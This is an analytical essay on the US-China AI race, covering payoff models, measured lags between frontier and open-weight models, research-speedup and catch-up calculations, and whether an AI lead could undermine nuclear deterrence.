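With A = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 10, the loser has to keep more than half of the winner's prize. If c is only 2, the loser has to keep more than 90 percent. The table shows the payoffs in four cases with the same A and x.

| B | c | T | R | P | S | Temptation | Fear | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | 6 | 16 | Never enough |
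| 80 | 10 | 84 | 90 | 80 | 76 | −6 | 4 | 40% |
| 80 | 2 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 2 | 4 | Never enough |
| 95 | 2 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 94.5 | −1 | 1 | 50% |

The third case is awkward for people who see AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention, which suggests a low danger cost c as well as a high B. A low c makes acceleration more tempting, so the game can remain a prisoner's dilemma even when the prizes are close. But much less is at stake, since each state gets 88 instead of 90 when both accelerate, compared with 50 instead of 60 in the first case.

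A small chance of disaster can also undo much of the reassurance. Suppose c is 10 and a government expects prizes of 100 for the winner and 80 for the loser, but sees a 10 percent chance that the loser would be subjugated, with a prize of −100. The expected gap between the prizes rises from 20 to 38. Fear rises from 4 to 7.6, and the government needs to be 76 percent confident in its rival's restraint, up from 40 percent. If it puts the chance of subjugation above about 17 percent, it is back in a prisoner's dilemma. Diffusion theorists therefore have to persuade governments that a decisive lead is very unlikely, not just that it isn't the most probable outcome.

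### Competition without a final winner

The United States and China would still compete if neither could dominate the other. JPMorganChase's research center describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will give it an unassailable strategic advantage, and China as betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. China's bet is much closer to Ding's theory.

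Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a contest over markets and network standards. China has a protected home market and enormous production capacity, but it needs customers abroad to make money from AI beyond the models. The United States cannot match that scale alone, so Rhodium recommends a coalition of allies that would set standards for trusted networks and give their companies a market large enough to justify investing.

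Some of these contests may have lasting winners, since customers who have built their systems around one standard find it expensive to switch. But the loser keeps its government and its armed forces, and can compete again in the next generation of products. The game is therefore repeated, which makes cooperation easier.

A strategy designed for a single decisive race could do badly in this kind of rivalry. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* compares current American policy to the race for the atomic bomb and argues that the policy could weaken the country's long-term position and neglects the workers whom AI will displace.

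### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

The best reason to doubt that the history of earlier technologies applies is that an AI able to do research and skilled work by itself might remove the shortage of skilled people on which Ding's theory depends. Engineers and managers had to learn how to redesign factories for electricity. Such an AI could itself rewrite a company's software, plan its production and train its staff, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

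Some developers expect such systems soon. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that he now believes AI research will become fully automated, and that the result would be almost impossible to forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its successor without human help. Code volume is an imperfect measure of progress, because engineers may produce much more code without making discoveries eight times as fast.

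Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI has improved rapidly at tasks with easily checked results, but that a gap is opening between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This result is limited to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the evaluation as models improve. Their argument about institutions would still hold with better agents, since a faster researcher still has to wait for a clinical trial. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they deny that AGI would make a truly post-human bureaucracy possible. Bostrom's expectation that an AI project could grow without the usual problems of large organizations depends on something close to such a bureaucracy.

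Another answer is that automation would help followers too. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which models how AI could speed up its own development, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. At that rate, training a model to today's level would take about a ninth as much computing power two years from now. A follower with access to the better methods could then reach the leader's present level with much less computing power than the leader used. It would not necessarily catch up, because the leader could use the same methods to move further ahead.

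Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on which AI shortens more, the lead itself or the time the leader needs to turn capability into power. A country with a one-year lead that needs ten years to re-equip its forces will lose the lead long before it can use it. If automated engineers and factories cut the ten years to six months, the same lead would leave the country six months to act.

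## How long a lead lasts and how much it is worth

If AI makes research *m* times as fast as normal, a lead of *L* months is worth *L* × *m* months of ordinary progress. A six-month lead at ten times normal speed is worth five years. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive depends on this multiplication.

But the follower speeds up too once it has the same kind of AI. If it repeats the leader's path L months later, the gap at any moment equals the leader's progress over the past L months. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and reaches tenfold speed in January. When the follower reaches tenfold speed in July, it is five years of ordinary progress behind. The gap then stops growing, and the follower can cover those five years in six months. If the leader later drops back to normal speed because it runs out of chips or easy discoveries, the gap shrinks to six months of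 ordinary progress within half a year. The leader's very large advantage therefore lasts only about as long as the acceleration.

Copying can keep the gap from growing that large. If the follower gets hold of the leader's research AI *k* months after the acceleration starts, the gap settles at

L + (*m* − 1)*k*

months of ordinary progress. With a six-month lead and tenfold speed, that is 60 months if copying takes six months, 24 if it takes two, and 15 if it takes one. Each month of secrecy adds nine months to the gap. All of these are months of research, and an army still has to build whatever the research produces.

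### How far behind the followers are

Most analysts measure a follower's lag by finding when a leading model first reached the same score. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index. On that index, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146.5. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April, which puts DeepSeek about seven and a half months behind. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies built every model at the frontier and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

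The measured size of a lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI put the model about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied two. DeepSeek scored 97 percent against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one public set of mathematics problems, but 44 against 78 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

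Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably measure models' abilities better. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 percent relies on private questions or withheld answers. The gap between closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12, although the new subjects it added may explain part of the increase.

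The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could cut the American lead to "weeks". However, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found in their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was six months behind overall, which was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

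*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, based on a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The table shows how far behind some leading open-weight models were when their weights became public.

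| Model | Weights public | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64 to 93 days behind in a month because time passed, without either model changing. The measure is also only backward-looking. By December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach that.

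Open and closed models are also an imperfect stand-in for China and the United States. American companies release open-weight models too, and by Raschka's measure the best of them is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones show different trends since 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) finds that the lag peaked near ten months in December 2024 and fell to 2–3.5 months by mid-2026. But *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) finds a slight increase, from three months in an October 2025 analysis to four months since January 2026.

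Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and finds that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems optimistic, because a follower that relies on copying has less to copy as it gets closer.

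News reports often give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 6 percent in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These numbers are hard to convert into time, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will have close scores even if their abilities are far apart.

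The evidence fits a Chinese lag of roughly three to eight months, which has probably narrowed since late 2024. None of these measurements suggests the three-year lead in Amodei's example. But when research is faster, more progress happens in the same number of months, so the gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months stays constant.

### What closes the gap and what widens it

Published research helps followers because they can skip the failed experiments that led to it. China and its rivals now both benefit, since China produces 23 percent of the world's AI publications, The Next Web reports. But companies hold back a lot even when they seem open. None of the 16 notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data.

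Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including what didn't work. The migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent, according to the same Stanford report. That deprives American laboratories of skilled people, but it also means fewer researchers will learn American methods and take them home.

In distillation, a follower trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than rediscovering how to produce those answers, but the copy may do better on tests than in practice, as thezvi suspects of Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason the model is weak at developing cyber exploits. Distillation might have this effect because commercial models refuse many hacking requests and so give a follower little to learn from. Distillation also depends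 on the leader offering its model to customers. A company that kept its best system for its own research would give up revenue, but rivals could no longer train on that system's answers.

Whatever the leader chooses to sell, a rival could close the gap in capability at once by stealing a finished model, though it would still need chips to run many copies. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes American accusations of intellectual property theft, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. In the example above, a rival that stole a research AI after one month, instead of developing its own after six, would cut the eventual gap from 60 months of ordinary progress to 15.

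American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, but so far the gap in capability has been much smaller than the gap in computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, which came out four months later and scored 3.5 points lower. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Laboratories also need chips to test new ideas and to run any AI that does research. A shortage that has set China back a few months so far could therefore set it back further once each extra chip adds another automated researcher.

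Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training continually on their users' feedback. A company that releases its weights for others to run sees much less of how people use its model.

The measured lags leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lead is the measured lead plus the time the leader keeps its models in-house, minus the time the follower keeps its own in-house. If the measured lead is five months, and American laboratories wait three months before release while Chinese ones wait one, the true lead is seven months. Unreleased models matter most for an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory can use them to do research before anyone outside sees them. If American companies released less, China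 might look closer than it was.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a tenfold speedup, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade", is likely if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. Their forecast is about technology in general. In AI research today, the clearest sign of a speedup is in programming, where Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they used to.

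Suppose writing code takes half the time in a research project and AI does it in an eighth of the time. The other half takes as long as before, so the project takes 56 percent of its original time and *m* is only about 1.8. A six-month lead is then worth about 11 months of ordinary progress.

Experiments may limit the speed of research more than people do. Researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and even a faster thinker has to wait for the result. If that wait takes up 30 percent of a project and AI cannot shorten it, research can become at most 3.3 times as fast. A six-month lead would then be worth at most 20 months of research at the original speed. For research to become ten times as fast, the work that AI cannot speed up would have to take less than a tenth of the project's original time.

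AI could get around part of this limit by choosing better experiments, testing ideas on smaller models, or getting more work out of each chip. It could also run many experiments side by side, but that takes more chips, which may bring diminishing returns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Four times as much computing power would then make research only twice as fast, and a tenfold speedup from chips alone would take a hundred times as many chips.

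In Gan's model, much of the acceleration therefore comes from better AI. The fast period begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast with the second AI as with the first. The whole period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the last half of the progress takes about three months. The tenfold figure and the square root are both assumptions. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

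The same equations show why a constant lag can become more dangerous. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of the fast period to 1 at the end. A follower that repeats the leader's path six months later starts 0.06 points behind. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.29, so the capability gap is twelve times as large even though the lag is still six months. If there is a level at which AI can disable an enemy's defenses, a lead that was harmless at the beginning could be enough to do so near the end.

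### How long a leader could stop

Gan's main question about followers is how long a leader could halt before its rival caught up. The answer depends on where the follower's progress comes from. In the model,

follower's speed = its own research + δ × (the gap in capability)

The second term is diffusion from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. If the leader stops, the follower approaches quickly at first. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last part mostly through its own research. If *a* is the speed of that research, which stays constant in the simplest version, and G is the gap when the leader stops, catching up takes

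(1 / δ) × ln(1 + δG / *a*)

months. When copying initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, this is twice the original lead. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months.

Gan took both the six-month lag and the roughly 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Both figures are judgments, not findings about China or any other country. Gan then calculated how much copying would make them consistent. The full model, in which research accelerates, implies that diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

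The next table varies the mix while keeping the follower six months behind. The second column gives the speed of the follower's own research as a share of the leader's at the same capability and date.

| Progress from copying | Own research speed | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 |
| None (equal computing power) | 100% | 4.4 |

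In the last row, the follower has as much research capacity as the leader and copies nothing. It catches up in less than six months because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. If it could also copy the leader, it would catch up even sooner.

The 12-month case may make the follower too weak. If the two countries differed only in computing power, the square-root rule would mean that a follower with 13 percent of the leader's research speed had less than 2 percent of its research computing power. Epoch AI's rough estimates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 imply a ratio of about 6 percent, which would give the follower a quarter of the leader's speed and a catch-up time of a little over nine months. The computation used for a single model is a poor measure of a country's whole research effort, but the comparison suggests that a leader should not count on a full year.

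A halt would also become riskier the longer it lasted. If both countries halt but keep adding chips, a follower that secretly resumes will advance faster than it could have at the start. In the main case, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year halt and 5.7 after two years, even though the visible gap stays the same. Inspectors would therefore have to find violations sooner each year. Gan calculates that the two countries would stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after about 19 months, but that figure depends on payoffs and costs chosen for illustration.

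A leader that is overtaken can still win the race, however. Gan considers a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits until the end. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the fast period first, at about month 40. In this case the sucker's payoff, which goes to a state that restrains itself while its rival accelerates, would be disastrous only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting harm. A follower with equal computing power would not slow down in this way.

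The model can also be used to compare the policies that Aschenbrenner and Amodei emphasize. Halving diffusion, which represents better security, lengthens the follower's 12-month catch-up time by 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents chip controls, adds 1.3 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Security looks more effective here partly because Gan starts with a follower that makes most of its progress by copying.

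As China relies less on American ideas, chip controls become more valuable relative to secrecy, and the ranking of the two can change. In the simpler version of the model, with constant research speeds, a 10 percent cut in either copying or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months when catching up takes 12 months. When catching up takes nine months, the cut in research still adds 0.6 months, but the cut in copying adds only 0.3.

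## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A research lead would alarm a rival most if it allowed the leader to disarm that rival. The major nuclear powers rely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. A country that keeps this capability could fall behind in every other kind of weapon and still destroy the leader's cities. Invading it would be extremely dangerous, and threats against it would have limited effect. In the RAND model, the loser's prize, B, might be low, but the loser would not be conquered. The military half of the winner-take-all belief therefore depends on whether AI could eliminate second-strike capability.

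Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence a more important question than which country develops AGI. If deterrence survives, they argue, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, nuclear powers will take dangerous steps to preserve it, whichever country is ahead.

### Fearon's case that deterrence survives

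In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues in detail that nuclear deterrence would survive an AI lead, whether in AGI or superintelligence. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary more because a state could use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army than because of their explosive power.

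Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today North Korea's nuclear arsenal makes invasion too dangerous, and the Kim regime has kept building nuclear weapons despite America's enormous advantage in warheads, tanks and wealth. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AGI would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because nobody invaded North Korea in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea also has China as an ally and can bombard Seoul with conventional weapons.

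Fearon compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more, as it usually will when its own survival is at stake.

To overcome nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon doubts that any leader could be confident that such a strike would succeed. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody can rehearse the operation against the real target. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To have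 a 99 percent chance overall, it would need 99.99 percent reliability against each target, and it would have no realistic way to measure that beforehand.

Fearon also looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, a superintelligence can't predict the choice before the order goes out. It also couldn't predict whether a particular war will happen years from now, because too many small, invisible events affect the outcome. Even if it designed a brilliant drone swarm, people with conflicting interests would still have to make thousands of decisions about factories, budgets and training. This last limit would matter less if robots did most of the manufacturing, as Aschenbrenner expects.

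Fearon compares some arguments about AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Anyone who assumes that AGI can do anything physics allows has already assumed that every defense will fail. Fearon says he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case.

His conclusion applies only to states that position their nuclear forces well. He accepts that AGI could make today's forces more vulnerable and that restoring them could be costly and dangerous. Even then, he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

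### What even a superintelligence could not compute

Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book by Edward Geist of RAND, which argues that better computers will not make a disarming strike reliable. According to Lin's (2025) review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, one of its two main reasons is that data can be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore, and that theory can't come from the same unreliable data.

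Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Each new sensor rules out some wrong interpretations of the battlefield but also adds information that the computer must reconcile with everything else. Suppose two satellite images, taken an hour apart, each show ten similar trucks. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one image with those in the other. A third image raises the number to about 13 trillion. Computers can find the best match between two images quickly without checking every possibility, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more images.

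Lin adds two qualifications. The theory concerns the worst possible cases, and an attacker might face an easier one. Computers can also find approximate answers to many problems much faster than exact ones. However, approximation helps less with a disarming strike than with most military tasks. A commander can win a tank battle after finding 95 percent of the enemy's tanks, but a single missed submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

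Lin agrees with Geist that the defender would adapt. The defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures against a simulated attack. AI might even help the defender more than the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's idea that AI could become a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective rather than making the battlefield transparent.

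Geist and Alvin Moon apply this kind of reasoning to AGI more generally in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper. According to Fearon, they discuss limits from both computational complexity and the laws of physics. The physical limits are firmer, because no machine can send a signal faster than light, while an intelligent machine might avoid a hard computation by collecting different data or changing the plan.

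### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces.

In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani say that AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar to find submarines. But seawater blocks radar, and the ocean is vast and increasingly noisy. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender could also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines from decoys or keep its submarines in protected waters near home.

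The United States has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Even then, it could not have destroyed all Soviet nuclear forces at once. Winter-Levy cites an estimate by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years, although an estimate in years is a poor guide if AI greatly speeds up research.

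Mobile missile launchers are probably easier to find, because AI is good at recognizing patterns in large numbers of images. In unclassified models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker uses nuclear weapons to destroy the whole area where a launcher might be, so AI helps the attacker by making that area smaller. The defender can make it larger by driving the launchers faster. A launcher that doubles its speed can reach four times as much area in the same time, at least on open ground. Decoys and netting over roads would also help the defender.

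A country can deploy some of these countermeasures, such as netting and dummy trucks, fairly quickly even if it is far behind in AI, but submarines take much longer to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. If research went ten times as fast as normal, rivals could make more than a century of ordinary progress in those 11 years, though they would still have to build whatever they invented.

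### Missile defense

Aschenbrenner also expects much better missile defenses, with robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles.

Nuclear missiles are a harder problem. Intercontinental missiles fly at up to 20 times the speed of sound, arrive in about 30 minutes, and can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Robot factories could lower the cost, but even a small failure rate would still be disastrous, since a defense that stopped 99 percent of 1,000 warheads would let ten through.

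A rival would also have time to respond, because nobody can build a national missile shield quickly or in secret. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, cites an official estimate of three years for the planned American system, Golden Dome, and calls it generous. In that time, a rival could build more missiles or find another way to deliver its warheads. Fearon mentions smuggling them into the target country or hiding them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Some of these alternatives would make a nuclear accident more likely.

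### Attacks on command systems

An attacker could leave a rival's weapons intact and try to stop anyone from ordering their use. Lalwani says the American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and communications networks. AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the more plausible danger. A cyberattack might disable early warning or block launch orders, although the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking a nuclear response.

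States can protect themselves by disconnecting critical systems from outside networks and keeping backups that use different software. They can also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if a nuclear attack destroys the country. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could allow more people to order a launch, or that states could build systems that retaliate automatically.

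Governments could change standing orders much faster than they could replace a communications network. But orders that gave more people or machines the power to launch would increase the danger of an accidental or unauthorized attack. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it failed to defeat deterrence.

### Combining the attacks

Even if an attack disabled command systems for only a few minutes or hours, that could be long enough to destroy more missiles on the ground, leaving fewer for missile defenses to stop. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction, and that a successful first strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours.

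Suppose a country has 600 deliverable warheads, about the size of China's whole stockpile, and is hit by a first strike. The table shows the chance that none of its surviving warheads reaches its target, if the defense has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Destroyed by the first strike | Warheads left | Defense stops 90% | Defense stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 0.2% | 55% |
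| 95% | 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 99% | 6 | 53% | 94% |

A defense that would be useless against the full arsenal becomes important when few warheads are left. Even in the best case shown, the attacker has about a 6 percent chance of losing at least one city. The calculation also doesn't include the possibility that a single flaw could affect every interceptor at once.

Whether an attacker would accept such odds depends on the prize. Tan compares the value of a successful first strike, V, with the damage from retaliation, D. If π is the chance of success and the attack itself costs nothing, striking pays when

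V > D(1 − π) / π.

At 53 percent, the prize must be worth almost nine-tenths as much as the loss from retaliation, compared with about one-sixteenth at 94 percent. Tan assumes that in an AGI race the follower has no credible second strike, because the leader dominates it in every domain. If Fearon is right, that assumption is wrong for any follower with well-protected nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, and that its safety depends on how it uses that time. China could probably protect itself because it can use its own AI to improve its forces. Russia has many more warheads than China but little capacity to compete in AI, so it might decline until its government became vulnerable. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. On this view, a decisive advantage is least likely against China,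 the rival that American advocates of racing worry about most.

### Conventional superiority

An AI leader could also leave its rival's nuclear forces alone and win elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib expect the leader to do well in proxy wars, where the rival has too little at stake to make nuclear threats credible. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war credibly over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

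Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital. He worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could disperse its missiles among submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, but it would need to do so before the attack, and Fearon recognizes that the speed of implementation could matter. He guesses that AGI would favor defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

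A country with an AI lead could also make a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. This strategy is risky because nobody knows exactly which demand would provoke a nuclear response. A rival's leaders may respond violently to a minor provocation if they think their government or personal honor is at risk.

Conventional superiority would therefore still have value. States would still be tempted to seek a lead and afraid of falling behind, but the prize would be influence over disputed places, and the loser would keep its own territory and government.

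### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. During that time, the United States could attack Soviet cities with nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union could not respond in kind. If having a revolutionary weapon first allowed a country to dictate to its rivals, the United States should easily have been able to dictate to the Soviet Union in those years.

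Yet the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and tightened communist control over Eastern Europe. In June 1948, it blockaded the western part of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers eventually defeated the blockade with an airlift.

The nuclear monopoly still made it easier for the United States to cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947, and then to promise to defend Western Europe. It may also have discouraged Stalin from attacking the Berlin airlift, although it is hard to know how much it mattered.

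The United States didn't obtain more partly because it had few bombs. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

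Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. NSC-68, a major strategy paper of April 1950, rejected the idea, arguing that an attack probably wouldn't force a surrender, that the Soviet Union might still overrun most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. Before the Soviet test, the government also thought it had more time. In 1948, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

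The United States gained little from its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, even though the Soviet Union could not destroy American cities. China can destroy them now, so in this respect a modern AI leader would be in a weaker position and might gain even less from its lead.

But the comparison could also understate what AI might do, since a state that could disarm its rival with few deaths would have less reason to hold back. It might also be able to stop the rival from catching up, something the United States didn't try to do by force.

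### What nuclear threats have achieved

Later history also suggests that nuclear weapons are better at preventing attacks than at forcing concessions. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats of force that states made from 1918 to 2001 to get another state to change its behavior or give something up. The threats succeeded about 20 percent of the time when the state making them had nuclear weapons and 32 percent when it didn't.

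These figures do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because nuclear powers may make more ambitious demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to account for such differences and still found no advantage for nuclear powers. By contrast, Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) found that in crises between nuclear powers, the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way.

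Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best when a state can take what it wants by force and can carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do poorly on both counts, because they can destroy a city but can't occupy it, and using them could bring retaliation and worldwide condemnation. AI-controlled drones or cyberweapons might be better suited to coercion, since drones could help an army seize territory and a cyberattack could do limited damage at little risk to the attacker. The poor record of nuclear threats is therefore only weak evidence about what AI-based threats could achieve against a country without nuclear weapons. Carrying out a serious threat against a country with a secure nuclear arsenal would still be dangerous.

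### Real and perceived capability

Fearon could be right about what AI can do without reassuring a government. In the earlier example with prizes of 100 and 80, the prisoner's dilemma returned once the government put the chance of subjugation above about 17 percent. A government that thought its deterrent had an 80 percent chance of surviving, and expected subjugation otherwise, would put that chance at 20 percent and still accelerate.

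A false belief that a disarming strike is coming could also lead to an attack, as Mueller warns in his chapter in the same collection. He suggests that Chinese leaders facing defeat in the race might become desperate, as Japan's leaders were in 1941 when they began a disastrous war with the United States.

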